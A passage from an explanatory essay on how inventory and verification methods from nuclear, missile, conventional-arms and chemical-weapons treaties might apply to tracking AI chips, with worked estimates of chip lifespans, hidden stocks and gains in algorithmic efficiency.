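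The position in 2026 is worse. In June the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could give no information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges or on whether Iran was still making them. In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station that month.

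In its latest report to members, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA singled out an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (CNA, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

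According to The Jerusalem Post, diplomats expect any new deal with Iran to begin with a fresh baseline, but some gaps in the record are too old to fill completely. A new count would cover only the machines Iran chose to show. It would take intelligence work and searches to determine whether there were others.

### Missiles, one by one

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, without inspectors. They relied on satellites, so they counted silos and submarines, which satellites could see. The two sides accepted on-site inspection in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and, as Baker points out, only later for the long-range missiles that mattered more to them.

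New START, which Washington and Moscow signed in 2010, had the most detailed item account of the treaties still in force in this decade. It set three limits for each side:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on them, with each bomber counting as one
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

The third limit exists because launchers are reusable. The owner of an empty silo or submarine tube could load it again, so it still counted toward the limit until it was destroyed or converted to another use.

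Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier made up of letters and numbers. Twice a year the two governments exchanged databases of what they held and where. Between exchanges they notified each other when an item moved, changed status or left the force, usually within five days. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, which let each side follow an individual missile from the factory to its destruction.

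Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts gave the inspectors a list showing how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the crew opened its front section under a cover that hid the design so that the inspectors could count the warheads. The inspectors saw only that missile opened, but the hosts could not know beforehand which one it would be. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than declared, a single random pick would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding one with extra warheads, and ten picks would have had a 65 per cent chance. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, and the inspectors did not count them.

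To remove an item from the count, a government had to follow an agreed procedure. For example, it could blow up a silo or dig it out, then leave the site visible to the other side's satellites. The other side could also send inspectors. Destruction caused few disputes, but conversion was more contentious. The United States met its limits partly by altering 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Both sides agreed on the number of tubes and bombers, but Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible.

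In 2023, Baker found no known major failures in the inspection systems of New START and the two predecessors that also used inspectors, though few parties are known to have attempted serious violations. The New START system stopped for political reasons. The United States and Russia halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and both countries then stopped sharing data. The treaty expired in February 2026. Each country can still count the other's silos by satellite, but it cannot read serial numbers or count the warheads on a missile that way.

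### Tanks and guns by the tens of thousands

In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which covered far more equipment. Each bloc could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each could have no more than 16,500 of its tanks in active units and had to keep the rest in declared storage.

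Tracking each of these items with its own identifier and repeated notices would have been a heavy burden. Each year, the CFE states instead exchanged lists of how many items of each type every unit held and where the unit was based. They notified each other again when a unit's holdings changed by 10 per cent or more. Inspectors arrived at short notice, counted the vehicles at a site and compared the total with the list. They could also ask to search areas where a state had declared nothing.

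The treaty did require attention to individual items when a state destroyed them. Inspectors could record a tank's serial number or mark the tank before the work began, then check it again afterwards, so that a government could not present the same wreck twice. The rules for destruction were detailed. A state could cut a tank up, blow it up, use it for target practice, or drop a steel wrecking ball on it until the hull had cracked in at least three places. It could also convert a limited number of tanks into civilian vehicles such as bulldozers, fire engines and cranes. By the end of the reduction period in 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment.

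The treaty's limits did not apply east of the Urals, and before it was signed the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles there. This broke no rule, and the equipment was as usable there as it had been in Europe. Western governments objected, and in 1991 Moscow promised to destroy or convert some of it, including 6,000 tanks. A regional limit can work for equipment that is slow to move, provided somebody monitors the borders, but it reveals little about how much a country owns.

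Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended theirs. By then Russia was taking thousands of Soviet-built tanks and guns, many of them older than the treaty, out of storage to replace its losses in Ukraine.

### The chemical industry's ordinary machines

A chemical reactor can make pesticide one month and nerve agent the next, whereas a tank or a missile is always military equipment. To deal with this dual use, the Chemical Weapons Convention divides the equipment of weapons plants into two classes.

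The Convention's Verification Annex calls equipment "specialized" if it belongs to the main production train of a weapons plant, including its reactors and the equipment that separates and purifies the product. Machines for filling munitions are also specialized, as is anything that has touched a Schedule 1 agent such as sarin, or would if the plant ran. So is equipment built or installed specially for weapons work, such as special containment enclosures. "Standard" equipment is what the chemical industry generally uses, along with items such as fire-fighting and communications equipment.

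The class of an item thus depends partly on its design and partly on where it has been. Two identical steel reactors from the same manufacturer can belong to different classes because one of them made sarin. Inspectors have a chance of proving this from residues in the vessel. (A chip that has trained a forbidden model carries no such residue.)

The Convention treats the two classes differently in several places:

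| | Specialized equipment | Standard equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Past trade in weapons-production equipment | States declare transfers since 1946 | Not on the list |
| Weapons plant that a state destroys | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Weapons plant that a state converts to peaceful use | Destroyed | May stay |
| Factory that made only metal parts for chemical munitions | Dedicated moulds and dies destroyed | Destroyed or converted |

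A state could convert a plant to peaceful use only if it showed a compelling need, and inspectors kept the right to enter the converted plant at any time for ten years. States declared 97 production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23.

Under the Convention, a converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful chemical factory that handles no Schedule 1 chemicals. The drafters did not require it to be incapable of making weapons, because even an ordinary pesticide factory would fail that test. They aimed to remove the advantage of a purpose-built plant, and accepted that any country with a chemical industry keeps some ability to make chemical weapons.

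Outside the former weapons plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention relies mainly on declarations of chemicals and on inspections. This was sensible for standard equipment, because reactors, pumps and pipes fill thousands of factories, and a government that had to scrap a few could buy others. Counting them all would have meant keeping an inventory of much of the world's chemical industry without learning what any of it was making. The Convention limits vessels directly in only a few places, such as the one small facility where a state may make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective research. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the total volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres.

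The two classes are the closest precedent for AI chips because they come from the one treaty that had to deal with general-purpose machines. The precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control such machines by counting them, because the Convention strictly controls only equipment whose design or history links it to weapons. For other equipment, inspectors have to look at what goes in and what comes out.

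### What an item account needs

Where treaties did count equipment, the arithmetic is simple:

items that should be present = items at the last count + items made or received − items sent away − items destroyed

This is the material balance applied to whole objects. As with reactor fuel assemblies, one missing launcher is a real discrepancy, whether the state owns ten or eight hundred. The method's weakness is that one object can stand in for another. If inspectors visit two halls on different days and the machines carry no marks, a government could show them the same 100 machines twice. It could then claim to have 200 when it has only 100, or declare 200 and hide the other 100. Identity marks prevent this, as do lists of permitted locations and notices of movement. The lists and notices also let inspectors treat a machine found in the wrong place as a violation without having to prove what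 it was being used for.

Machines aren't used up in a reaction, so treaties also need a formal step for removing them from the count. A centrifuge that an operator reports as broken might be running in another building, so inspectors have to see the broken machine or watch it being destroyed. Proposed chip registers would adopt all of these steps.

| | Iran deal | New START | CFE |
|---|---|---|---|
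| Items counted | Centrifuges, rotor tubes, bellows | Missiles, launchers, bombers | Tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, aircraft, helicopters |
| Identity marks | Numbers on rotor tubes and bellows | Unique identifier for each missile and bomber | Serial numbers or marks at destruction |
| Permitted places | Named sites, chiefly Natanz | Declared bases and facilities | Declared sites, with limits from the Atlantic to the Urals |
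| Notice | Reports of changes in the inventory | Notice of movements and changes of status | Yearly lists and notice of larger changes |
| Leaving the account | IAEA confirms a failure before replacement | Agreed elimination or conversion, open to inspection | Destruction or conversion before inspectors |

Tracking individual items was practical when there were few enough of them. New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers, few enough to follow each missile separately. Iran had some 20,000 centrifuges in three plants. The CFE's limits allowed about 158,000 items across both blocs, so the parties gave up continuous tracking of individual items and counted totals for each military unit instead. It also helped that the owners were governments, which could order their armies or atomic agencies to keep the lists, and that the items were not traded on an open market.

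It helped even more that most of the equipment had a single military use. The treaty limited possession, so inspectors didn't need to know how a missile had been used since their last visit. Centrifuges are the exception among the items these agreements counted, because the same machine can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Inspectors could tell these uses apart by measuring the uranium that came out.

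## Is an AI chip more like uranium or like a centrifuge?

Inspectors can check enrichment by measuring uranium. Whether they could check AI work in a similar way depends on what corresponds to uranium, and a common answer is the chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for American security policy, says the main goal of "compute security" is to treat advanced chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. It also says the amount of compute largely determines what an AI model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield.

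Dwarkesh Patel put the comparison to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026. Huang, who has an interest in the answer because his company sells the chips, called it "a lousy analogy". His objections were mostly about trade. He said that China can make chips itself and that, by Patel's logic, one could just as well restrict electricity.

### The analogy and its footnote

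In an appendix diagram, Sastry and colleagues match the steps from ore to enriched uranium with those from raw materials to a trained model. Chips correspond to yellowcake, the input to enrichment, and models below or above some level of capability correspond to low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, which gives outsiders a chance to monitor them. Belfield, one of the co-authors, reuses the diagram in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) to argue for a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

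In a footnote in the same appendix, Sastry and colleagues note that a chip is where the process happens, while the material being processed is data. An individual chip is therefore comparable to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They mention this as one of several ways in which the analogy with uranium is inexact. The difference matters a great deal for accounting, because inspectors weigh uranium but count centrifuges.

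The appendix also says that both inputs have a measure of quality, which is enrichment level for uranium and operations per watt for chips. Enrichment level shows how much work remains before the uranium can be used in a bomb. But operations per watt measures a machine's efficiency, like the separative work a centrifuge does per kilowatt-hour, so a higher figure doesn't mean that a chip is closer to being a dangerous model.

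The table compares both readings with a real enrichment plant.

| | Enrichment plant | AI, if chips are the uranium | AI, if chips are the centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | Uranium hexafluoride | Chips | Data |
| Machine | Centrifuge | Nothing left for this role except the building | Chip |
| Unit of work | SWU | FLOP, but the "material" performs it | FLOP |
| Energy | Electricity | Electricity | Electricity |
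| Product | Enriched uranium, made of the feed | Model weights, which contain no part of a chip | Model weights, shaped by the data but not made of them |
| Waste | Depleted uranium | None, as the chips remain | Heat, while the data remain |

A centrifuge is a better comparison for an AI chip than uranium is. The uranium comparison fits only the energy row, while the centrifuge comparison also fits the machine and the unit of work. But the centrifuge comparison doesn't fit the feed, the product or the waste, which are what inspectors measure at an enrichment plant.

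### Twelve runs a year

For a whole cluster, the earlier formula for computing work becomes

operations = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time

Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Suppose a developer reaches 40 per cent of that speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A cluster of 100,000 H100s then performs

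100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 4.0 × 10^19 operations a second

At that speed, the cluster takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. It could complete about twelve such runs in a year, and inspectors would find the same 100,000 chips at the end as at the beginning.

Centrifuges and AI chips are both reusable, but a centrifuge hall needs fresh uranium for every batch, while chips need only electricity for another training run. By the separative-work arithmetic used for Iran, a hall that produced 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium a month, about one significant quantity, would need 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium for each batch. In a year it would take in 73 tonnes and leave nearly as much in tails. If deliveries stopped, the hall would have nothing to enrich.

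An agreement to limit AI can set its threshold in total operations or in operations per second (FLOP/s), as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*. A threshold in FLOP/s resembles a limit on enrichment capacity and does not account for how long the chips run. At the same utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would also reach 10^26 operations, but in a little under ten months. *Superintelligence Strategy* supports its case for controlling chips by citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between models' scores on standard tests and the compute used to train them. But the number of chips determines only how fast a developer can supply that compute.

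A FLOP is also a less definite unit than a kilogram. Nvidia rates the H100 about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a developer who can train in the 8-bit format might finish in 15 days. The rating for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 67 trillion operations a second. An agreement would have to specify the number format.

China's official statistics convert all computing capacity to its theoretical peak in 32-bit arithmetic, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Operators report every quarter, and inspectors visit at least a tenth of the machine rooms. The total covers only the number of chips and their peak speed. To calculate how many operations the chips had performed, the ministry would also need to know their utilisation and how long they had run.

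### Nothing passes from the chip to the model

All the uranium-235 that goes into an enrichment plant must come out in either the product or the tails. Training has no equivalent balance, because no part of the chips ends up in the model and the chips lose no weight that an inspector could measure.

A developer can still calculate roughly how much work a run should take. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each adjustable number in the model and each token of training text (a token is a word or part of one). Take two models with 100 billion numbers each:

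| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the model | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Training text | 2 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens |
| Training work | 1.2 × 10^24 operations | 1.2 × 10^25 operations |
| Size of the file, at two bytes a number | 200 gigabytes | 200 gigabytes |

Model B took ten times as many operations to train, but its file is no larger. Only Model B exceeds 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models. An inspector could test both models and might well find that B is more capable, but that would be weak evidence of how many operations each took, because a better algorithm can produce the same ability with fewer. Regulators currently depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has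 an independent technical way to check reported training compute.

The chips may also have done more work than the rule of thumb implies. Of the six operations, two calculate the model's output and four work out how to adjust its numbers. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole output calculation raises the total from six operations to eight, a third more work for the same model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the actual and calculated counts normally agree when a model is only answering queries. They can differ widely during development, because developers also run experiments and abandon failed runs, and that work may not appear in the final model at all.

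Inspectors in South Africa could reconstruct more than a decade of enrichment because the depleted uranium was still there. Computation in a data centre leaves behind only heat, which soon dissipates. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computations. The operator may have kept logs, but inspectors would have no material to check them against.

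The formula at least sets an upper limit. Even at full rated speed, 100,000 H100s can perform no more than 2.6 × 10^26 16-bit operations in 30 days. The amount of thiodiglycol a factory buys similarly limits how much mustard gas it can make, but inspectors could also analyse the factory's ink to see how much of the chemical had gone into lawful products. They can't recover operations from a chatbot's answers, so an operator who claims to have spent the month answering queries can't prove it by handing over the answers.

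Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that would link a model to a record of the computation used to train it. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that had access to all the data and instructions going in and out. These processors would sign claims about what their chips had done. By combining the claims from many chips, a state could prove that it had trained a particular model with fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. However, the record would be only as reliable as the enclosure and the software, whereas an operator who falsifies the records at an enrichment plant still has physical uranium to hide or explain. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions of their system may have to compromise on security.

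### A product that anyone can copy

The Iran deal capped the stock of enriched uranium because partly enriched material is a head start on a bomb. A trained AI model is likewise a head start on the next one, because a developer can train it further, often with a small fraction of the original compute.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that many models one generation behind the leading ones are free to download. Removing these models' safeguards takes only a little extra training. The models are like partly enriched uranium that anyone with an internet connection can obtain.

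A cap like Iran's 300 kg would not work for models. Iran could get below its cap by diluting uranium or selling it abroad, and either way it no longer had the material. A developer who sells a copy of a model keeps the original, and if the developer deletes the original in front of inspectors, there may still be a copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion numbers at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Ansari cites work suggesting that the size of such files may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect. That could help a company catch a thief, but it won't help an inspector if the company makes the copy itself.

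Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. A bomb design can also be copied, but a government that obtains the design still needs uranium or plutonium. Somebody who obtains the weights has the finished product and can skip training, the step that needed the most chips.

Running the model still takes chips, and running many copies at once takes many. Patel made this point to Huang when he argued that a million AI hackers would be far more dangerous than a thousand. A limit on chips can therefore restrict how many copies of a model run at once, but not how many exist.

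An agreement that doesn't cap the product has to rely much more on controlling the machines. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes two main ways to prevent large-scale training, which are to ensure that nobody has the necessary chips or to have inspectors verify that nobody is using them for it. Where verification can't give enough assurance, the draft requires owners to switch the chips off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off.

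### Data and electricity as the missing material

If chips are like centrifuges, data are the obvious candidate for the material fed into them. Sastry and colleagues call data the raw material that compute processes. But they also class data as non-rivalrous, which means that using data doesn't reduce the amount available for other uses.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a run of 10^26 operations could train a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. At about four bytes a token, that is roughly 70 terabytes of text, which fits on a few large hard drives. Inspectors who checked the drives would find the same text before and after the run. The developer could use the text again the next month, in the same country or another, and the closing inventory would not show that it had been reused.

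The amount of data does not determine the amount of work either. With the same 17 trillion tokens, a model a tenth of the size would take a tenth of the operations. A developer can also train on the text several times in one run, or use existing models to write more of it, whereas an enrichment plant cannot make its own uranium. Counting data would also require developers to show inspectors one of their most valuable secrets. There may be good reasons to check the content of training data, for example for instructions for growing pathogens, but inspectors could not use that check to measure how much computing had taken place.

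Electricity, however, is used up, and meters measure it well. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s. At that rate, the 29-day run would draw 100 megawatts and use about 70 gigawatt-hours. A modern centrifuge plant uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so enriching 28 kg of uranium to weapons grade takes about 0.27 gigawatt-hours. The training run would use about 260 times as much.

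A material balance works for uranium but would not work for electricity. None of the electricity remains in the model, and the number of operations per kilowatt-hour depends on the chip, the number format and how efficiently the developer uses the hardware. Electricity also powers everything else in the building. A meter reading can still be useful evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests, for instance, that it could indicate undeclared chips if a site draws more power than its declared chips should.

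### What the uranium comparison can support

Sastry and colleagues write in their appendix that the technical methods for monitoring uranium would not work for compute. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot pick them up. Nor can inspectors use the many nuclear inspection methods that rely on matching radiation to the exact composition of the material.

The claim here is about institutions. States have tracked a sought-after dual-use technology around the world for decades, few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and no terrorist has used one. Sastry and colleagues think the nuclear regime is partly responsible, and they call it a "proof of concept". They add that chips may in one respect be easier to control, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each dual-use good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of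 exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reads Sastry and colleagues as adapting the logic of input control. She argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example by making ambitious proposals easier to discuss or by showing that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. The material balance is a good example of such a policy.

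Not everyone accepts this defence. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that no input to AI is as easy to keep from others as plutonium or enriched uranium. Compute comes closest, but smugglers have already taken advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. These are serious doubts about whether governments can keep chips from a determined buyer, but they apply equally if the chip is compared to a centrifuge, because centrifuges have also spread against the wishes of the states that had them. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from a European enrichment company in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

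The comparison with uranium is most useful for tracking where chips are and who holds them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and making sure monitored chips follow the rules. For the first two tasks, an agency can learn a good deal from how the IAEA tracks uranium through inventories, seals and reports of every transfer. The centrifuge is the closer precedent for the third, although inspectors monitor centrifuges partly by measuring uranium, which a data centre does not have.

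## What happens to the accounts when the input lasts for years?

An embargo on uranium stops a secret enrichment plant once its stock runs out, but an embargo on chips only stops a secret AI programme from growing. A year into the embargo, the programme can still do most of what it did before.

How fast it declines after that depends on how long chips last. Most of the public debate about chip lifespan comes from investors, who want to know what the chips will earn. An inspector would need to sort through their figures before using them.

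### The stock equation

The number of chips a state still has working is the sum of its past deliveries, each multiplied by the share that has survived:

S(t) = Σ D(i) × s(t − i)

S(t) is the surviving stock in year t, D(i) the number of chips delivered in year i, and s(a) the share still working at age a. Take a state that received 20,000 chips four years ago, 40,000 three years ago, 80,000 two years ago and none since. If 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, s(a) is 0.91^a, and the state still has

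20,000 × 0.686 + 40,000 × 0.754 + 80,000 × 0.828 = about 110,000 chips

After two years without a delivery, that is still 79 per cent of everything it ever received. For an input that a factory uses up within the year, s falls to zero at once and only the latest delivery matters. To estimate an undeclared stock of chips, inspectors need to know how many were delivered in every year since the oldest working chips arrived.

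An embargo is also likely to begin when most of a state's chips are fairly new. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a state's deliveries have grown at that rate for some time, about 84 per cent of its capacity will be less than two years old when deliveries stop, and most of those chips will have most of their working lives left.

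### Interrupted jobs and dead chips

The best-known figure for chip failures comes from Meta's 2024 account of training its language model Llama 3 405B. During 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unplanned interruptions. Meta traced 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. That makes 220 faults in about 2,400 chip-years, or 9 per cent a year. TrendForce, a market-research firm, reported this as an annual failure rate that would reach 27 per cent in three years, and the figure has circulated in that form since.

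Meta, however, counted interruptions. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that most memory errors go away once the chip stops using the damaged part of its memory and the operator restarts the job. In the formula for computing work, an interruption lowers the utilisation, while a dead chip lowers the number of chips. Training can lose a lot of time to interruptions. Meta's earlier OPT-175B model, trained on 992 A100s (the generation before the H100), needed more than 105 restarts, about one every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an estimate that dealing with failures took 56 per cent of the training time. But Meta finished both models, and most of the chips were ready for the next one.

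Replacement records are better evidence of how many chips die. Zeoli reports that the operators of Delta, an American academic supercomputer, replaced six cards while running 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. The annual replacement rate was 0.36 per cent for the A100 and 0.82 per cent for the H100. The H100 rate rests on two cards, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Even the top of that range is a third of the figure from Meta's run. Zeoli adds that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, which are older than the A100, for five and a half years, and that only 0.4 per cent of them ever had a double-bit error, which memory can detect but not correct.

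Higher estimates of chip failure rates have weaker support. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years. It relies partly on an unnamed Google architect, who said that heat and electrical stress make a heavily used GPU fail in one to two years, or three at most. The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that this source knew how often Google retires its chips, since someone who knew the rate would probably have given it. He also notes that Google says it runs eight-year-old chips of its own design at full utilisation, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have reasons to make their hardware look durable, but Amazon's claim would be risky to invent because many employees could contradict it.

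In its model of the world's stock of AI chips, Epoch AI assumed that a chip lasts five years on average. Each chip failed about once every nine years in Meta's run and once every 2.9 years on Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs, and Epoch AI took the midpoint. It notes that these failures did not necessarily disable the chips permanently, so both figures are lower bounds on a chip's life.

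### Old chips that still earn money

Companies usually stop using a chip before it breaks. Zeoli reports that Google's cloud business shut down its last P100s in September 2026, about nine years after that chip's launch, and that Microsoft's cloud business retired the V100 after eight years. The chips still worked in both cases. A newer chip does more work with the same electricity and floor space, so at some point the old one is no longer worth keeping in the data center.

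Leading developers stop using a chip for frontier training sooner. According to Epoch AI, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years for the V100 and its successors. A frontier model here is one of the ten largest by training compute when it is published. The median covers only five chip designs. A chip no longer used for frontier models may still be able to train large ones, since its owner may simply have bought something faster. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known clusters still mainly used chips of the H100's generation at the end of 2025, when Nvidia had already been selling the next generation for about a year.

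Another measure of lifetime is the period over which an operator spreads the cost of its servers in its accounts. A longer period lowers the yearly cost and so raises profit. Amazon lengthened its period from three years to four in January 2020, and to six by 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). In January 2025 Meta moved most of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to its annual report, cited in Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026). Also in January 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers to five years because AI hardware was changing so fast.

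In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the industry of stretching these periods to inflate profits, calling the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" (Fortune, 2025). According to SpaceDaily, Burry and the Princeton researcher Mihir Kshirsagar put the realistic life at two or three years, and the analyst Gil Luria warned that chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years.

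Prices in 2026 have not supported this so far. Renting an H100 cost 35 per cent more in October than in January, and even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said in March 2025 that hardly anybody would want the H100's generation once its successor arrived. By autumn 2026 he was saying that what people used to think of as a four-year cycle was probably eight years or more (quoted in Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*). Huang was selling chips both times, so the rental prices are better evidence than either remark, although they mostly reflect a shortage of computing power and could fall again even if the chips still work.

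Most of this dispute is irrelevant to a state with a hidden stock. Cloud companies scrap working chips to make room for better ones, but a programme under embargo has no better ones and will presumably run its old chips until they fail. If inspectors used Burry's two or three years to decide when a hidden stock no longer mattered, they would stop looking while most of the chips still worked.

### A hidden stock after three years

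Suppose that a state has 100,000 undeclared chips when it enters an agreement, and that it cannot get any more. The table shows how many would still work under three assumptions about failure.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82% die each year (H100 replacements on Delta) | 99,200 | 97,600 | 96,000 | 92,100 |
| 9% die each year (every GPU fault in Meta's run counted as a death) | 91,000 | 75,400 | 62,400 | 38,900 |
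| Average life of 5 years (Epoch AI's model) | 99,600 | 90,900 | 50,000 | Under 100 |

In Epoch AI's model, chip lifetimes vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so few chips fail early and many fail around the fifth year. Only a quarter would last six years. That fits badly with Amazon's claim about its A100s, some of which were more than five years old at the time, and with the P100s that Google was still renting out. For a site whose owner can't send anything back to the manufacturer, a loss rate of 9 per cent a year is a reasonable guess, though probably a high one, and it leaves about 75,000 chips after three years.

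If those chips were H100s working at the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 of them would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The shrinking stock could complete about 33 runs of that size over the three years.

### Growth of the world's stock, and better algorithms

While the hidden chips fail, the rest of the world keeps buying more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If it continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock would be 15.6 times as large after three years. Allowing for failures, a hidden stock that began as 1 per cent of the world's would then be about 0.05 per cent.

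Algorithms also improve, so developers need fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. If efficiency triples every year, each operation achieves 27 times as much after three years. The 75,000 surviving chips could then do what would have taken about two million chips at the start. A model that needed 29 days on the original 100,000 chips would take about a day and a half on the surviving ones.

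In general, a hidden stock's effective capacity after t years is

N × ((1 − f) × g)^t

where N is the original number of chips, f the share that fails each year and g the yearly gain in efficiency. With f at 9 per cent, the effective capacity grows as long as g is above 1 / 0.91, or about 1.1. An efficiency gain of a tenth a year is enough to make up for all the failures.

Every published estimate of the gain is well above that, but the estimates differ widely. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, and the range runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, put it at about fourfold in January 2025. Over three years these differences compound enormously:

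| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 75,400 survivors match, in chips at the start |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 440,000 |
| 3-fold | 2.0 million |
| 4-fold | 4.8 million |
| 5.3-fold | 11 million |

A hidden programme would probably gain less from new methods than the leading companies. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of compute, and that small models had improved far more slowly. A programme that can't add chips would miss some of that gain. Some new methods also rely on features that old chips lack. The A100, for example, has no hardware for the 8-bit floating-point format that developers now often use in training. The programme also has to obtain the new methods, which is harder if companies keep them secret than if researchers publish them.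 Even so, a gain of 1.8-fold a year would leave the surviving chips with more than four times the effective capacity of the original stock.

So the hidden stock makes up a smaller share of the world's compute but becomes more capable in absolute terms. The purpose of the agreement determines which of these changes matters.

| Aim of the agreement | What matters | The hidden stock after three years |
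|---|---|---|
| No training run above a fixed number of operations | Surviving chips | A 29-day run takes 39 days |
| No model above a fixed level of ability | Surviving chips and efficiency | Equal to two million chips at the start (at threefold a year) |
| No party far ahead of the others | Share of world compute | About a twentieth of its original share |

The last row assumes that everyone else keeps buying chips. If the agreement stops chip production everywhere, the declared chips age at the same rate as the hidden ones, and the hidden share stays the same. If it also requires owners to switch off declared chips, the hidden share of the chips still running rises. An old hidden stock therefore matters more under a strict agreement than under a loose one. Algorithmic progress doesn't affect the comparison if all parties have the same methods, because it increases what everyone's chips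 can do by the same factor.

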